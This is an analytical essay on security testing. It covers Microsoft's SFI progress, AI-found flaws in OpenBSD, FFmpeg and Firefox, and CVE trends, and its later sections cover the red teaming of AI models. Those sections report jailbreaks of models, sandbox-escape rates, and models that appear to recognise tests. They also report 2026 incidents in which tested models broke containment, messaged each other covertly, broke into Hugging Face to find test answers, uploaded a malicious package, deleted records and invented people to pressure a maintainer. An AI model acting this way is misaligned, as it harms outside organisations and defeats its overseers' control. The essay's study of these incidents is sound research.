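In April 2025 Microsoft said that 16 of its 28 objectives were nearing completion or had made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists 18 in those categories or better. Only three of these had reached their target, more than two and a half years after the programme began. Microsoft sometimes changes its objectives, so the two totals may not be exactly comparable.

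Microsoft says that by April 2025 it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers for 11 months to the programme, which it calls the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects an earlier version of that claim because Microsoft did not halt development of its main products, as it had in 2002. Willingness to delay products is better evidence of a company's priorities than the amount of labour it commits. The review board had asked Microsoft to consider putting new cloud features on hold until security improved substantially. Robert Joyce (2024), a member of the board, was more positive in *Cyber Safety Review Board* and said he had seen significant efforts to deal with outdated technology.

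Nearly all these figures come from Microsoft and describe work it has done, such as the share of systems with a particular protection. They don't show how much less often attackers succeed. Public vulnerability counts help little, because cloud companies have not always assigned CVE numbers to flaws that customers don't have to patch themselves. The board asked the companies to start assigning them, and by the November report Microsoft had published 53 CVEs for such flaws since January 2025. An increase in its cloud CVEs could therefore just mean that Microsoft is disclosing more of its flaws.

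### What testers could have found before release

A review of Microsoft's code before release would have missed most of the failures behind the 2023 breach. Microsoft built its business identity system after its consumer one, so the first testers of the consumer system could not have tried its keys on business accounts. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021. Fixing every flaw in the code would not have led managers to resume replacing keys, revealed the theft or given customers the records they needed.

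The error in checking tokens is an exception. When Microsoft introduced the shared list of keys, a tester could have signed a token with a consumer key and tried it on a business mailbox. The board believed that without this error the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer. But the stolen key would still have opened consumer accounts, and the attackers read 503 personal accounts as well as those of the 22 organisations. The test would also have had to happen when Microsoft changed a service already in use, perhaps years after launch.

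The breach shows that a company can be well known for secure development and still run a service badly. It doesn't show that Microsoft's earlier reforms failed to improve its code, because the SDL could have reduced flaws in Windows and SQL Server while the company neglected keys in another part of its business.

Red teams can test how a company runs its services only while those services are operating. For example, they can try to obtain a signing key, use it to forge a token and see whether anyone notices. Microsoft says it added protections for its signing keys in response to its red team's research after the breach. *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's July summary, reports the lesson that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". Even a simple automatic check of the 2016 key's age would have revealed the problem more than two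 years before the attack.

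## What AI bug-hunting found in old, hardened software in 2026

Searching a product again later with a much better bug-finder can show what an earlier test missed. This happened to much important software in 2026, because AI models became good enough to find flaws in code that people had been auditing and fuzzing for decades.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes about a month of tests at Anthropic with the model that later found the attack on HAWK. The researchers put each program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain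 flaws. Another copy then filtered out the trivial reports.

The oldest flaw they found was the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. It was in code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived, and it let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings, none as serious. OpenBSD's developers added the faulty feature in 1998, after the big audit that preceded version 2.2, so that audit could not have caught it. The developers' later reviews missed it, and so did outside researchers.

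Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and published papers on how to do it. The mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. As with qmail, a test at launch could have found the mistake but not a way to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit for anything worse than a crash.

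A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that continuously fuzzes important software. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where the projects accept input. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while two slightly older Claude models took complete control of none. An attacker with the newer model could therefore do much more to the same projects, even though they had not become less secure between the tests.

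### What Mozilla found in Firefox

Mozilla started searching Firefox for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and fixed 22. It then used a newer model, Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more in Firefox 150, released in April. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the doubts that followed. Mozilla's official notice for Firefox 150 had only 41 CVE entries, and just three credited Anthropic's team. SecurityWeek suggested that most of the other flaws were minor or that attackers couldn't reach them. Bruce Schneier called the launch of Mythos Preview "a PR play by Anthropic" and pointed out that the security firm Aisle had reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models.

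Two weeks after its announcement, Mozilla broke down the 271 flaws by severity in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It had rated 180 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 were low.

There were few CVEs because Mozilla groups flaws that it finds itself into shared entries. Three entries for Firefox 150 covered 154, 55 and 107 flaws, or 316 in total, including some found by other methods. The three entries that credited Anthropic concerned earlier reports and included none of the 271. Mozilla's old complaint about Microsoft's bulletins could now also be made about Mozilla, on a larger scale.

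The critics were right to ask about severity, though, and Mozilla's ratings are only a partial measure of it. Mozilla rates a flaw as high if it causes a dangerous type of crash, generally without checking whether anyone could build a working attack. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection. The 180 flaws might therefore be useful to an attacker, but probably far fewer of them would have been enough on their own.

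Models are also getting better at turning flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to write attacks using flaws that Mozilla had already patched in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. These ran against the engine alone, without the browser's other protections. But in a separate test on an unnamed browser, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

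Some of Firefox's earlier hardening held. In JavaScript, many objects inherit their behaviour from a shared template called a prototype, so an attacker who alters the prototype can change how trusted code behaves. Researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by doing this. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nobody could alter them, instead of fixing each escape separately. Its logs from 2026 record many failed attempts by the AI models to use this route. This is good evidence that removing a whole class of attack can protect a product against much better attackers than its designers had faced. However, Mozilla made the change in response to reports on a browser already in use, not a test at launch.

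### Reports arrived faster than repairs

Anthropic also searched hundreds of other open-source projects. The figures below come from its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and cover findings up to 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
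| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| All reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but this includes flaws that someone had already reported and others that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate may also be lower for the 3,225 findings that went straight to maintainers, since Anthropic prioritized the most serious findings for review. The 629 patches are therefore the most reliable measure of useful results, though they lag behind the reports.

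As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and many more possible flaws still needed checking. Flaws had become easy to find, but people still had to check and repair them, and small open-source projects have little time for that. This strengthens the case for finding flaws before release, when developers are already working on the code.

### Why nobody agrees on Microsoft's total

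Microsoft's CVE counts rose even more visibly. The security company Tenable counted 1,130 CVEs in Microsoft's monthly releases in 2025, up from 1,009 in 2024. Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) put the 2026 total at more than 5,100 by 10 November. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 by 30 November, compared with 1,178 in the first 11 months of 2025.

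The table compares totals for Microsoft's main monthly release with KBY's count for the whole month. For July, the lower figure is from Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) and the higher is from a forum's copy of Microsoft's release note, *July 2026 Security Updates* (2026). For September and October, the lower figures are KBY's, and the higher ones are from Kapko's *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (2026) and Kovacs's *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (2026).

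| Month in 2026 | Main monthly release | Whole month |
|---|---|---|
| July | 570 or 622 | 662 |
| September | 972 or 974 | 998 |
| October | 1,408 or 1,413 | 1,475 |
| November | 1,093 | 1,115 |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the dates they cover, because Microsoft also publishes some flaws on other days. Counts differ more if a tracker includes flaws in other companies' code. In July Microsoft republished 428 CVEs for Chromium, on which its Edge browser is based. KBY leaves these out, and adding them to the 622 would give 1,050. For 2025 as a whole, KBY quotes a total of 1,244 from Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, which is 10% higher than Tenable's. All these differences are small compared with the increase, which is more than fourfold.

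Microsoft attributes much of the increase to AI. In April, a spokesperson told CRN that the month's release did not reflect a significant rise in AI discoveries (*Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*). By May, Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) reported that AI models were finding more problems, mostly of well-understood kinds, in code its staff had "already studied closely", and that Microsoft had not changed its criteria for deciding which flaws need a fix. In early July, Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) described a new system for scanning Windows on a large scale. KBY's monthly count tripled in July, from 220 to 662.

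Microsoft tested the scanner on two Windows components with known flaws and reported that it found 96% of the confirmed flaws from the past five years in one component and all of them in the other. This suggests that such a tool could have caught nearly all of those flaws before release, had it existed then. But the models may have learned about some of the flaws in training, and Microsoft may have chosen components that suited the scanner.

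We can't compare these totals with the early figures for Microsoft's SDL. Microsoft used to leave out flaws that its own staff found, as Mozilla complained in 2007, but the 2026 totals include many such flaws. Microsoft also doesn't publish when each flaw entered the code. The 5,552 may include some flaws that two decades of testing missed and others that were only months old.

### Whether attackers used more of them

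Attackers used very few of these flaws before Microsoft fixed them. KBY found that by 30 November, Microsoft had marked 21 of its flaws from 2026 as exploited, or one in 264. In the same months of 2025, it had marked 23, or one in 51.

Other records match KBY's counts. Tenable found 24 exploited flaws in 2025, and Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday* (2025) reported one in December, which leaves 23 for the first 11 months. For 2026, CyberScoop reported six in February and none in March, Kapko reported two in September, and Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reported one in November. CISA (2026) also added six exploited flaws to its public list on the day of the February release.

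However, the timing changed even though the yearly totals were flat. From January to June 2026, there were 13 exploited flaws, down from 19 in the same months of 2025. From July to November 2026, when the AI-driven releases arrived, there were eight, up from four a year earlier. Numbers this small could easily differ by chance, but they are a reason not to treat the flat total as proof that nothing changed.

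KBY counted 41 Microsoft entries added to CISA's list of exploited flaws from January to November 2026, up from 38 in 2025 and 34 in 2024. These totals are higher than Microsoft's own because CISA also adds old flaws when it learns of attacks. In May, for example, CISA (2026) added a Windows flaw from 2008. Krebs quotes a count of 217 additions across all vendors by 10 November 2026. heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* gives 245 for all of 2025. At the 2026 pace, the year would end with about 252, although vendors had published some 95,000 CVEs by then.

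Tenable researcher Satnam Narang told Kapko that AI was creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles. The one exploited flaw in Microsoft's November release is a partial exception, because a researcher found it with Claude, according to Greig.

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, warned that the single exploited zero-day in the November release doesn't mean attackers are exploiting fewer flaws overall (Childs, 2026, *The November 2026 Security Update Review*). He thinks AI is better at reversing patches than at finding flaws in software whose source code is secret. Attackers reverse a patch by comparing the program before and after the fix to work out what was wrong. They then attack customers who haven't installed the fix.

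Many customers are slow to install updates. WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. A count of zero-days leaves out attacks on devices that haven't installed an available fix. Every fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs, so a month with 1,475 fixes can make slow customers less safe even while it makes prompt ones safer.

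Attacks did increase late in the year. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were using cheap AI models with software originally designed for red teaming.

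The attackers' tools were still improving in December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

### Did the earlier testing fail?

The 2026 findings could mean that decades of testing achieved little. Microsoft had required security work at every stage of development since 2004, yet AI still found thousands of flaws, mostly of kinds that Microsoft's engineers already understood. If the company's training and scanning tools had taught programmers to avoid such flaws, we would expect fewer of them.

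But the flaws found in 2026 are only the ones that earlier testers missed or that developers added later. Nobody can count how many more there would have been without the earlier testing. Testers can remove nine-tenths of a large product's flaws and still leave thousands. The 2026 discoveries do show that a clean result from earlier tests was weak evidence that few flaws remained, as Karger and Schell had argued about Multics in 1974.

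Early testing may still have worked against the attackers of its time. No one publicly disclosed the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, and for most of that period finding it took rare skill and a lot of patience. A tester who removes every flaw that current attackers can find protects customers until attackers improve.

The weakness of this argument is that less-tested software may also have gone years without attacks. Carlini and colleagues also found a flaw in FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD, that let a stranger take complete control of a machine over the network. If nobody had used that flaw either, the lack of attacks may be due more to a shortage of skilled attackers than to testing.

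A better test would compare hardened and less hardened projects by the number of AI-found flaws per line of code, after equal searches. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The available evidence is only suggestive:

- The worst flaw in OpenBSD allowed a crash, while the worst in FreeBSD gave an attacker full control. Carlini and colleagues report the number of runs for OpenBSD but not for FreeBSD.
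- Anthropic's public list of CVEs has 13 entries for the encryption library wolfSSL and one for OpenSSL, which people had searched intensively since Heartbleed. Two of the 13 concern the same finding. Anthropic doesn't report how hard it searched either library, and it hasn't yet published most of its findings.

In both comparisons, the project with more security work did better. But most of OpenSSL's security work came after a disaster, not before launch.

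### Can defenders find all the flaws?

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, is more hopeful. He argues that a program contains a finite number of flaws and that defenders can now find them all. According to Expert Insights, he reasons that a top researcher could in principle find the same flaws as Mythos Preview but might need months for each. Attackers could afford that much work to find a single flaw, but defenders could not afford it for every flaw. Holley also wrote that Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people can discover and the model can't.

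If he is right, weak testing at launch matters less in the long run, because a company can clean up old code later. In the earlier example, if AI suddenly cut the average lifetime of a flaw from four years to three months, the stock formula implies that people would find about 468 flaws in the next year instead of 100, a rise much like Microsoft's, and about 107 the year after. The stock would settle at 25 flaws instead of 400. To reduce it further, developers would have to add fewer flaws, for example by scanning code before they release it.

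A surge in 2026 is therefore consistent with Holley's argument, but a better test is whether the counts fall again. Microsoft's monthly total fell from 1,475 in October to 1,115 in November, but it had also fallen in August, from 662 to 457, before more than doubling.

Firefox's record is hard to interpret because one CVE entry can cover many flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Firefox 150 fixed more than 300 flaws but had only 41 CVE entries. In November, Krebs reported that Firefox 160 fixed almost 100 CVEs, about half of them high severity. That is more than twice Firefox 150's CVE count, but it can't be compared with April's 423, which counts individual flaws. Without knowing how many flaws Mozilla grouped under each CVE, we can't tell whether undiscovered flaws are running out.

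The word "all" is also a problem, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Mozilla's search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. Mythos Preview then found 271 more flaws in nearly the same code, so few of them can have been introduced after the first search. A team that had stopped when Opus 4.6 found nothing more would have thought Firefox had far fewer flaws than it did, and a team that stops when Mythos Preview finds nothing more could make the same mistake. Holley's comparison with human researchers doesn't settle this, because future attackers may have models better at finding flaws than any human researcher.

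Still, defenders can be much safer without finding every flaw if they are the first to find and fix the ones attackers could find with the tools then available. In its account of the Mythos Preview work, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent flaws. It planned to have AI scan each change as developers add it to the code, which would repeat the launch test every day with the best model at the time.

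## What the record of AI models shows so far

The companies that make these bug-hunting models also red team them before release. Red teaming an AI model usually means trying to get harmful answers or actions out of it, as well as looking for ordinary flaws in the software around it.

### How testing before release became normal

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team grew out of the company's existing red teams. At first the team worked on conventional security flaws and on inputs that fooled older machine-learning systems. Between 2021 and October 2024, it tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations.

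Other developers also started testing early. *Generative Red Team Recap*, by AI Village, which runs AI events at the DEF CON hacker conference, dates adversarial testing of text models to 2019 or earlier. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it in March 2023, with help from more than 50 outside experts.

But ChatGPT, which ran on an earlier model, had already come out at the end of November 2022. People immediately began looking for ways around its safeguards and set up forums to share them publicly. They didn't warn OpenAI first, so the company had to fix the flaws while the public was using the product. Language models got organised testing much earlier in their history than browsers or mail servers did, but their first mass-market product still went through a period of penetrate and patch.

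The public attacks also nearly prevented the first large contest in AI red teaming. Sven Cattell of AI Village had interested a few developers in it during 2022, but they all lost interest after ChatGPT's release because their lawyers and communications staff saw hackers as part of the problem. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel, but a successful trial with 30 college students and White House support revived the plan. Eight model developers signed up, and in August about 2,200 people attacked their models at DEF CON. The organisers had agreed to wait six months before disclosing the findings. This delay suited an inspection of existing models better than a test that could hold up a launch.

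By 2026 the usual public record of pre-release testing was the system card, a technical report on a model's abilities, safety tests and limits. Testing can affect a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the company's decision not to make that model generally available. The cards also include some findings by outsiders. In the card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an external tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

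Developers write their own system cards and choose what to include, so *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how far outsiders can verify these cards.

### Why an AI model is harder to repair

OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a missing check to the code, which removed the flaw from every copy that customers updated. Developers can't fix a jailbreak in an AI model this way. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training, and developers generally can't tell which ones are responsible for a particular jailbreak. They can train the model further on examples of good behaviour, or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Both make harmful answers less likely but don't rule them out.

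Anthropic had to make this kind of repair in June 2026, just after it released Claude Fable 5, a general-access version of the more restricted Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, provide a way to exploit it. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that the remaining answers would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If failures were random and happened as often as 1% of the time, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, though developers can ban people who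 keep trying.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic said the safeguards were as strong as before. A developer who relaxes a classifier to help legitimate users has to retest it against the old attacks.

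Further training can undo a safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in October 2026 on biological models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked well at first, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training by whoever has the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that developers also can't patch open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

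Each new model needs testing again because it can be worse than its predecessors in some respects. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, for example. In OpenBSD, old code made up most of the system after seven years, so removing a flaw from it benefited many later versions. By contrast, a developer who trains a new model from scratch replaces all the weights, so old repairs survive only if the developer reuses the training examples, classifiers and tests they produced. These may be the most lasting product of AI red teaming, although they cover only failures already seen.

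Companies also give models new tools and access to more data after launch. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer could send a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant might follow them because language models often can't distinguish instructions from the text they are processing. A team that tested the model before the company connected it to a mailbox could not have tested that attack on the finished product.

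Better tools can also make the same model more capable. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, which raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. A launch test can therefore underestimate what a model will be able to do a year later, even if nobody retrains it.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

The UK institute has some of the best evidence that safeguards have improved, because its experts attack models from many companies. The table gives its main published results.

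| When | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four language models, using basic jailbreaks | Harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when testers made five attempts |
| 2024–2025 | A leading system's safeguards against biological misuse | Broken after 10 minutes of expert effort |
| Six months later | Another leading system's safeguards against biological misuse | Broken after more than 7 hours |
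| May 2026 | The newest ChatGPT's safeguards against helping hackers | Broken after about 6 hours |

The first result comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* and the last from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The middle two are from UK AISI, which describes the difference as about 40-fold.

That is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. The first could be broken with a technique that was already public, while the second required a new one. If somebody published the new technique, other attackers might be able to break the second system in minutes too, until the developer responded. Seven hours is less than a day's work for an expert, although the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

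The 2026 result doesn't show that progress has stopped, because there is no earlier figure for the same kind of request. The institute usually finds safeguards against biological misuse harder to defeat than those against other kinds, so six hours for hacking advice could be a considerable improvement.

The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested by December 2025. Simple, widely known methods still worked on some recent systems. In a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much work each company put into its defences.

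This supports the argument that companies should invest in security early. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from red teaming before release, because the same companies also changed how they trained models, added classifiers, monitored conversations and fixed jailbreaks that people found later.

### Fewer forbidden shortcuts in Anthropic's sandbox tests

Anthropic has measured a different problem, whether a model working on its own will break rules to finish a task. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where something outside the sandbox, such as a password, would help with the job. The test has 26 weakened sandboxes, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic now runs the test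 on new models before deployment.

Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used off-limits credentials or files in 39% of scenarios. The rate fell to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, and was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives results for a stricter measure, which counts only cases where the model had no reasonable authorisation to use what it found. The rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so they improved mainly in what they did afterwards.

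The rates also depend on the user's instructions. When Anthropic described the sandbox's limits and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. A company that leaves out such instructions may see much worse behaviour from the same model.

Even a 3.1% rate could matter in heavy use. If each case were independent, an agent that faced 100 situations like those in the test would have about a 96% chance of using something off-limits at least once. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so such situations are probably much rarer in ordinary work.

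### When a model suspects a test

These results are harder to trust if the model can detect that it is in a test, because it may behave differently outside one. Ordinary software rarely poses this problem. OpenSSL, for example, handles a malformed message the same way whether an auditor or an attacker sent it.

Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the suspicion changes behaviour, or by how much.

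A rough calculation shows what is at stake in the sandbox results. Let s be the share of scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 suspects a test, and suppose that it never breaks the rules in those. Its rate of rule-breaking in the other scenarios is then

3.1% / (1 − s).

If s is 43%, as in the audit, the rate is 5.4%, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. To explain the whole fall, s would have to be about 92%. But the sandbox test differs from the audit, and the audit counts only suspicions that visibly affected a choice, so s could be much higher than 43% in the sandbox test.

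A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. After several models attacked real companies during tests in 2026, Anthropic built a simulated version of one of these incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show what they would have done if they had thought the victims were real.

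According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute, which run the tests, disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested.

### Tests that reached real systems

The incidents that Anthropic was simulating had come to light in July and August 2026. Three organisations found that models they were testing for hacking ability had attacked outsiders. All three had switched off or reduced the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

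| Tester | How the models reached real systems | When the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out through flaws in a server that supplied software packages | Security alert on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first unintended internet access |
| Anthropic | A partner had left internet access on by mistake | Reviews in July and August, which found one case from January |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute had deliberately allowed internet access | 28 July, three days after the activity began |

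OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most elaborate case. Copies of an unreleased model, which were supposed to work separately, left one another messages on the package server. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the copies discussed were among those 198. Most of the copies already had the required answer but wrongly expected the grader to demand more, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

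OpenAI staff had seen some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the messages. They blocked some of the routes, rebuilt the server and resumed testing, but the models found new routes within days.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. In each case, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

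In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models. In ten runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it invented several people and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did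 so in one of 35.

These incidents were partly failures of containment. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. The UK institute had accepted the risk of an open internet connection when testing earlier models, and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some of its prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. Testing has always carried some risk of this kind. Karger and Schell's trap door also reached a real customer, though they had disabled it.

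But poor containment doesn't explain why the models attacked strangers' systems once they could. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted strong evidence that the systems were real.

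Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of behaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Mozilla was already using to search Firefox in February, but Anthropic did not find the incident until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, and it later scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. So a test can provoke behaviour that should worry the testers without anyone learning of it before release. Developers who test on this scale also need a reliable way to read the results.

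A defender of testing could say that such behaviour is better discovered in a test than in a customer's network. That argument holds for the UK institute's incident, which the institute contained within about an hour of discovery and which caused no harm that it could identify. The argument is weaker where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered the systems of companies that had never agreed to take part.

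### What defenders and critics disagree about

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue from Microsoft's experience that red teaming lets human testers explore new kinds of harm, while standard benchmarks measure known ones. In one operation, Microsoft's team found that a model that usually refused harmful requests typed as text often complied when the same requests were put in an image. They also argue for testing the whole product instead of the model alone, because many attacks combine weaknesses in different parts.

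Microsoft's "Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" shows that red teams find real problems. It doesn't report how many of those problems Microsoft fixed before launch, or whether the tested products had fewer incidents later. The last of its eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* makes the critics' case in a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". In an essay in that chapter, Cattell, who ran the 2023 contest and another in 2024, argues that when governments tell developers to red team their models, the developers mostly run evaluations, which look for known problems. No company can cover every possible input, so the most important flaws will often be those nobody thought to test for.

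Cattell also thinks developers describe their models' intended behaviour too vaguely for outsiders to say what counts as a flaw. The 2023 contest had run into a similar problem. In a trial at Howard University, according to AI Village, the organiser couldn't grade several entries because he lacked the cultural background to judge whether the model's answer was harmful. Cryptographers could tell much more easily what counted as a flaw in HAWK, because its designers had stated exactly how hard it should be to break.

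He would put more effort into disclosure programmes, in which outsiders report flaws after release and developers have a duty to respond. He would model these on the regulation of medical devices. As he describes it, the law sets a vague standard of "best efforts" before release but detailed requirements for handling reports afterwards. In the 2024 contest, nearly 500 people took part and 48 shared $7,850 in rewards. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event, which suggests that developers could draw on many more testers than they employ.

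Cattell accepts red teaming as one of those best efforts, so he and Microsoft's team disagree less than the chapter's title implies. They differ mainly over what governments should require. The Fable 5 episode supports Cattell's position, because people outside Anthropic found the important jailbreak after release, and Anthropic then opened a reward programme for reports of others. But the decision to withhold Mythos Preview had to be made before release, when no disclosure programme could have helped.

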